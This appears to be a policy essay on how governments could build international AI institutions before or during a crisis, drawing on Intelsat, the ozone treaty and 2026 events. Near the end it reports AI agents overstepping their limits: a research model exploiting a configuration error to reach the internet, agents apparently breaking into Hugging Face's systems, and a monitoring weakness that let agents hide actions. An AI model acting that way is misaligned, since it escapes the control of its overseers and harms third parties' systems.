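Most treaty proposals start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer that exceeded a set threshold would face audits or need permission to continue. The main threshold ranges from 10²¹ calculations in one proposal to 10²⁵ in another, a ten-thousandfold difference. EU law uses 10²⁵ to identify models it treats as posing systemic risks.

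Any such threshold has to fall over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. One draft treaty in the review has governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Other researchers suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustments would be too slow for that, since they take at least a year to go from proposal to law. Governments could instead let a technical body change the number, much as EU law gives this work to the AI Office.

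Governments could also borrow a rule from the ozone treaty, whose original 50 per cent cut was due to apply automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it. Suppose governments expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by two-thirds every year (an invented rate). A compute threshold of 10²⁵ would then drop automatically to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, and a government that objected would have to win a vote to prevent it. If the schedule turned out to be wrong, it would catch many harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

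Either method works only after governments have agreed on what to measure, just as the ozone treaty's parties first had to agree on which chemicals to control. Researchers still dispute whether to count the calculations a model uses after training, and some doubt that compute is a good guide to risk. Governments should therefore choose the measure in the years before a crisis, even if they have to set the number later.

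### Paying before there is a treaty

CEPI could fund COVID-19 vaccines thirteen days after scientists published the virus's genome because it already had money. Public bodies that work on AI have much less to spend than the companies they would have to check. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, and Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that a major AI company spends more than that in a week.

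Governments could use advance funding to keep crisis staff on duty and buy computers for testing. They could also risk money on equipment that a future treaty would need, such as chips that report their location and how they are used.

As an invented example, suppose this equipment would take two years and $500 million to develop, and there is a one-in-five chance that governments will one day want a treaty that depends on it. Developing it now would save an average of 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months. The expected waste is 0.8 × $500 million = $400 million, so the investment breaks even if each month saved is worth about $83 million. That seems cheap for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the calculation assumes that missing equipment is the only thing delaying the treaty.

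### Intelsat's interim agreements

Governments can also agree on temporary terms and promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends this approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system.

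In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The Americans were behind in rockets but ahead in communications satellites, and in May Kennedy announced that they would build a global system. His government also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building its planned network, which would mostly have served rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries.

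The United States kept the talks small by leaving out the UN and developing countries, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. It brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans, who negotiated as a group. In August 1964 these governments signed interim agreements under which members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology.

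| | Interim agreements | Definitive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | August 1962 | February 1969 |
| Text agreed | August 1964, after 24 months | May 1971, after 27 months |
| In force | August 1964 | February 1973, after 48 months |
| American votes | About 60%, and always more than half | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

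Votes depended on expected use, which initially meant international telephone traffic. The United States had a majority, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. If the Europeans held out for sixty days on a budget, contract or launch, another 8.5 per cent was enough, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

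Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought calls this quick and attributes the speed to American urgency, the small group and the interim terms. Intelsat began operating 32 months after the law of 1962 and 47 months after Kennedy's announcement, which is one month longer than the IAEA took.

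The talks on Intelsat's interim terms and those on its permanent terms took almost equally long to produce a text. The interim arrangement seems to have saved time mainly by avoiding a wait for ratification, although the later talks were probably harder because more countries took part and the United States was giving up control. The interim arrangement also let Intelsat launch a satellite almost eight years before the permanent terms took effect.

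European governments accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected their bargaining position to improve, and it did. The Americans cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, so each side gave up something it valued less than the other did.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, drafts a treaty based on this history. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and hold 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. To guard against an American takeover, every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. Each would also hold part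 of the encrypted model, if engineers can make that work.

Under the draft, definitive terms would follow within five years of AGI's development, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The comparison with Intelsat is weakest here, because the Europeans of 1964 could wait for permanent terms knowing that satellites would not make the United States permanently dominant. If AGI did, US allies would be negotiating those terms from a much weaker position. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead is growing, but a growing lead should also make allies more reluctant to accept bad terms at the start.

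In the war-of-attrition model, parties settle a short deal quickly because little depends on it. An interim deal over AGI might cover the years that decide the long-term outcome, and governments would then fight over it as hard as over a permanent one. Interim terms look better suited to incident reporting or shared testing, where a government could later correct a bad deal.

AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States might refuse to share it. Governments built much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies own most of the chips for AI. American AI depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make those chips. Forethought thinks this dependence could make a joint project more attractive to the United States but slower to negotiate than in 1964, when Europe conceded quickly after realising it couldn't build a rival system.

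### A danger and a prize

In the delay model, a crisis shortens a standoff only if it raises the harm from waiting proportionally more than the value of better terms. AI could raise both. If an AI crisis made each month of delay ten times as harmful and better terms thirty times as valuable, the expected wait would grow from thirty months to ninety.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the strategic value of advanced AI is already a major obstacle, because the United States and China each see it as an advantage that a rival couldn't match. Forethought, however, argues that if AGI creates enormous wealth, even a small share would be worth having, so governments might accept unequal terms. That could hold for a country that wants to be rich, but one that fears its rival may care only about who has more. Fear of a rival seems to be the stronger motive for the United States and China at present, while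 many smaller countries might be content with a share of the wealth.

The type of crisis matters too. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Crisis | Harm from delay | Value of better terms | Most plausible quick agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack banks in many countries | High and widely shared | Low | Warnings and joint technical defence |
| AI agents damage a power grid and nobody knows who sent them | High for the victim | Moderate, because an explanation may reveal secrets | A direct call and an exchange of evidence |
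| AI gives one country a large military lead | High for its rivals only | Very high | Emergency communication at most |
| AI replaces many workers within two years | High, but uneven | High, because some countries gain the profits | Mostly national measures |

Banking attacks come closest to the conditions of 2008. The military case looks more like the atomic talks of 1946, because the leading country would have little reason to hurry and its rivals would have strong reasons to catch up. Verification was difficult in 1946 and would be difficult in an AI transition too. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China can't accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods.

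**Disputed causes** would make agreement harder still. An AI accident may first look like an ordinary power cut or hacking attack. Hugging Face disclosed in mid-July that someone had broken into its systems, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The delay did little diplomatic harm because both companies were American. It could have been dangerous if the agents had got into a Chinese power grid.

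Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and rehearsals, but they accept that some people will reject almost any finding. Their example of success is a British and EU statement blaming Russia for cyberattacks. That shows allies can agree on a culprit, which is much easier than getting the accused government to agree.

**Private control of information** adds to the problem. Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident from its own territory, but an AI system can misbehave inside a company without leaving any trace abroad. Chesterman points out that companies decide what advanced AI to build and when to release it. In their 2024 agreement on digital technology, UN members made commitments of their own but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders could watch for strange behaviour in the public versions of AI systems, but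 this would miss anything a company hadn't released.

Governments still have some power over companies because they can cut off the supply of advanced chips or close a market. Chesterman warns that this power can depend on who is in office. The Biden administration adopted a broad rule on exports of AI technology in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce it.

**Uneven harm** would matter most when an agreement had to divide costs among countries. Countries with AI companies could earn money from the technology, while others might bear only the losses. Poorer countries also worry about losing access to it, so they may see strict rules as a threat. A promise to warn other countries of accidents, like the one governments made after Chernobyl, is less vulnerable to these disputes.

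### Eight months or twenty-four

The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on their hotline. That is quick for diplomacy, but AI could change a lot in that time.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both report that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months, although the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

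| Time that passes | What governments did in that time | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Brought the nuclear notification convention into force | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 8 months | Agreed on the Moscow–Washington hotline | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 16 months | Put the 1992 ozone adjustments into effect | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
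| 24 months | Negotiated Intelsat's interim agreements | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 46 months | Opened the IAEA | 95-fold | about 2,900-fold |

On the faster trend, a model that could do a 16-hour task would be able to do a 64-hour task eight months later. After 24 months it could do one that takes a person 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

These figures are extrapolations, and METR can't yet check them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos already reached that limit in the spring. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent results by up to 20 per cent. The trend could slow, and being able to do tasks four times as long doesn't make a model four times as dangerous.

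Even on the slower trend, a rule that names a compute level or a list of dangerous abilities could be out of date by the time it took effect. So could a draft that sits unused for two years, so officials would have to regularly revise any agreements they draft in advance. A promise to warn lasts longer if, like the 1963 hotline memorandum, it leaves open what counts as an emergency.

### Leicht's case against building early

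In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), Leicht writes that governments have almost no chance of founding useful AI institutions before a crisis. He treats Forethought's Intelsat paper, published the same month, as an example of what won't work.

His first reason is that no major power wants terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from anyone else on AI. Countries that followed a Chinese plan would risk losing access to American chips and models. Smaller powers know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain, and have little to bargain with. He thinks better verification technology doesn't remove the difficulty, because suspicious governments would still object to inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

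He also expects governments to change their minds about AI several times during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a fairly obscure subject. Once AI became famous, ministers and heads of government took over from officials, reopened old compromises and nearly let the law fail. Treaty talks might start with copyright and jobs and end up dealing with weapons, and the early bargains would then mean little.

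Leicht prefers to prepare in advance for narrow deals that leaders could make after a crisis. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little use for more ships. He thinks researchers should write many small proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting, using the language of the ministries that would carry them out. He also thinks they should brief countries that might help broker a deal, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. He admits that hurried summits can go badly wrong, as he thinks Versailles did in 1919.

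Forethought agrees that politics could change suddenly, but concludes that someone should work out a good design for a joint AGI project now, in case leaders abruptly decide to pursue one. It thinks they are most likely to do so if they come to believe that AI could soon improve itself extremely quickly, though it doesn't expect them to believe this.

Wilkinson and colleagues share much of Leicht's pessimism and also want modular drafts, but they would give institutions crisis duties in advance. The older cases support assigning these duties early, because the fast responses mostly relied on bodies that already had staff and contacts, which drafts alone can't provide.

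Those bodies had usually come out of earlier, smaller crises. Governments created the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum after the Asian financial crisis, CEPI after Ebola, and the IAEA's reporting guidelines after Three Mile Island. Leicht may therefore be right about when governments will act, and Wilkinson and colleagues about what they should build. A minor AI crisis could be the best chance to set up a modest body that governments would need in a larger one.

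The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is a partial exception to Leicht's argument. Chesterman says major changes in global institutions require a crisis, but offers the protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. The treaty took 28 months, which isn't very swift, but governments called for it two months before they learned of the ozone hole. However, companies could replace the product at issue at a tolerable cost, and AI companies have no such substitute to sell.

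### What did the incidents of 2026 produce?

The incidents of 2026 led to pauses at companies and a voluntary accord in the United States. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their own restricted environments. Anthropic had also halted some cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

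A company can stop its own work within hours, much as the Federal Reserve could lend dollars without asking anyone. But the company also decides when to start again, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has fixed the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

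On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments:

- Each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them out of systems they shouldn't enter.
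- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, but other reports haven't confirmed this.

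The companies have since accepted dates. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House said each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

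The companies signed the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in and could have it working a little over six months after the break-in, about as fast as the nuclear notification convention. The accord had several of the same advantages, including a small group, low cost and no need for ratification. But it is an arrangement between one government and companies, so it places no duty on any other country. The warning channel with China would need companies to have a duty to report incidents to the government, but neither law firm mentions one, and the auditors' findings go to each company's own board.

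Binding rules could still follow. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, is investigating several AI companies. In October, Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027.
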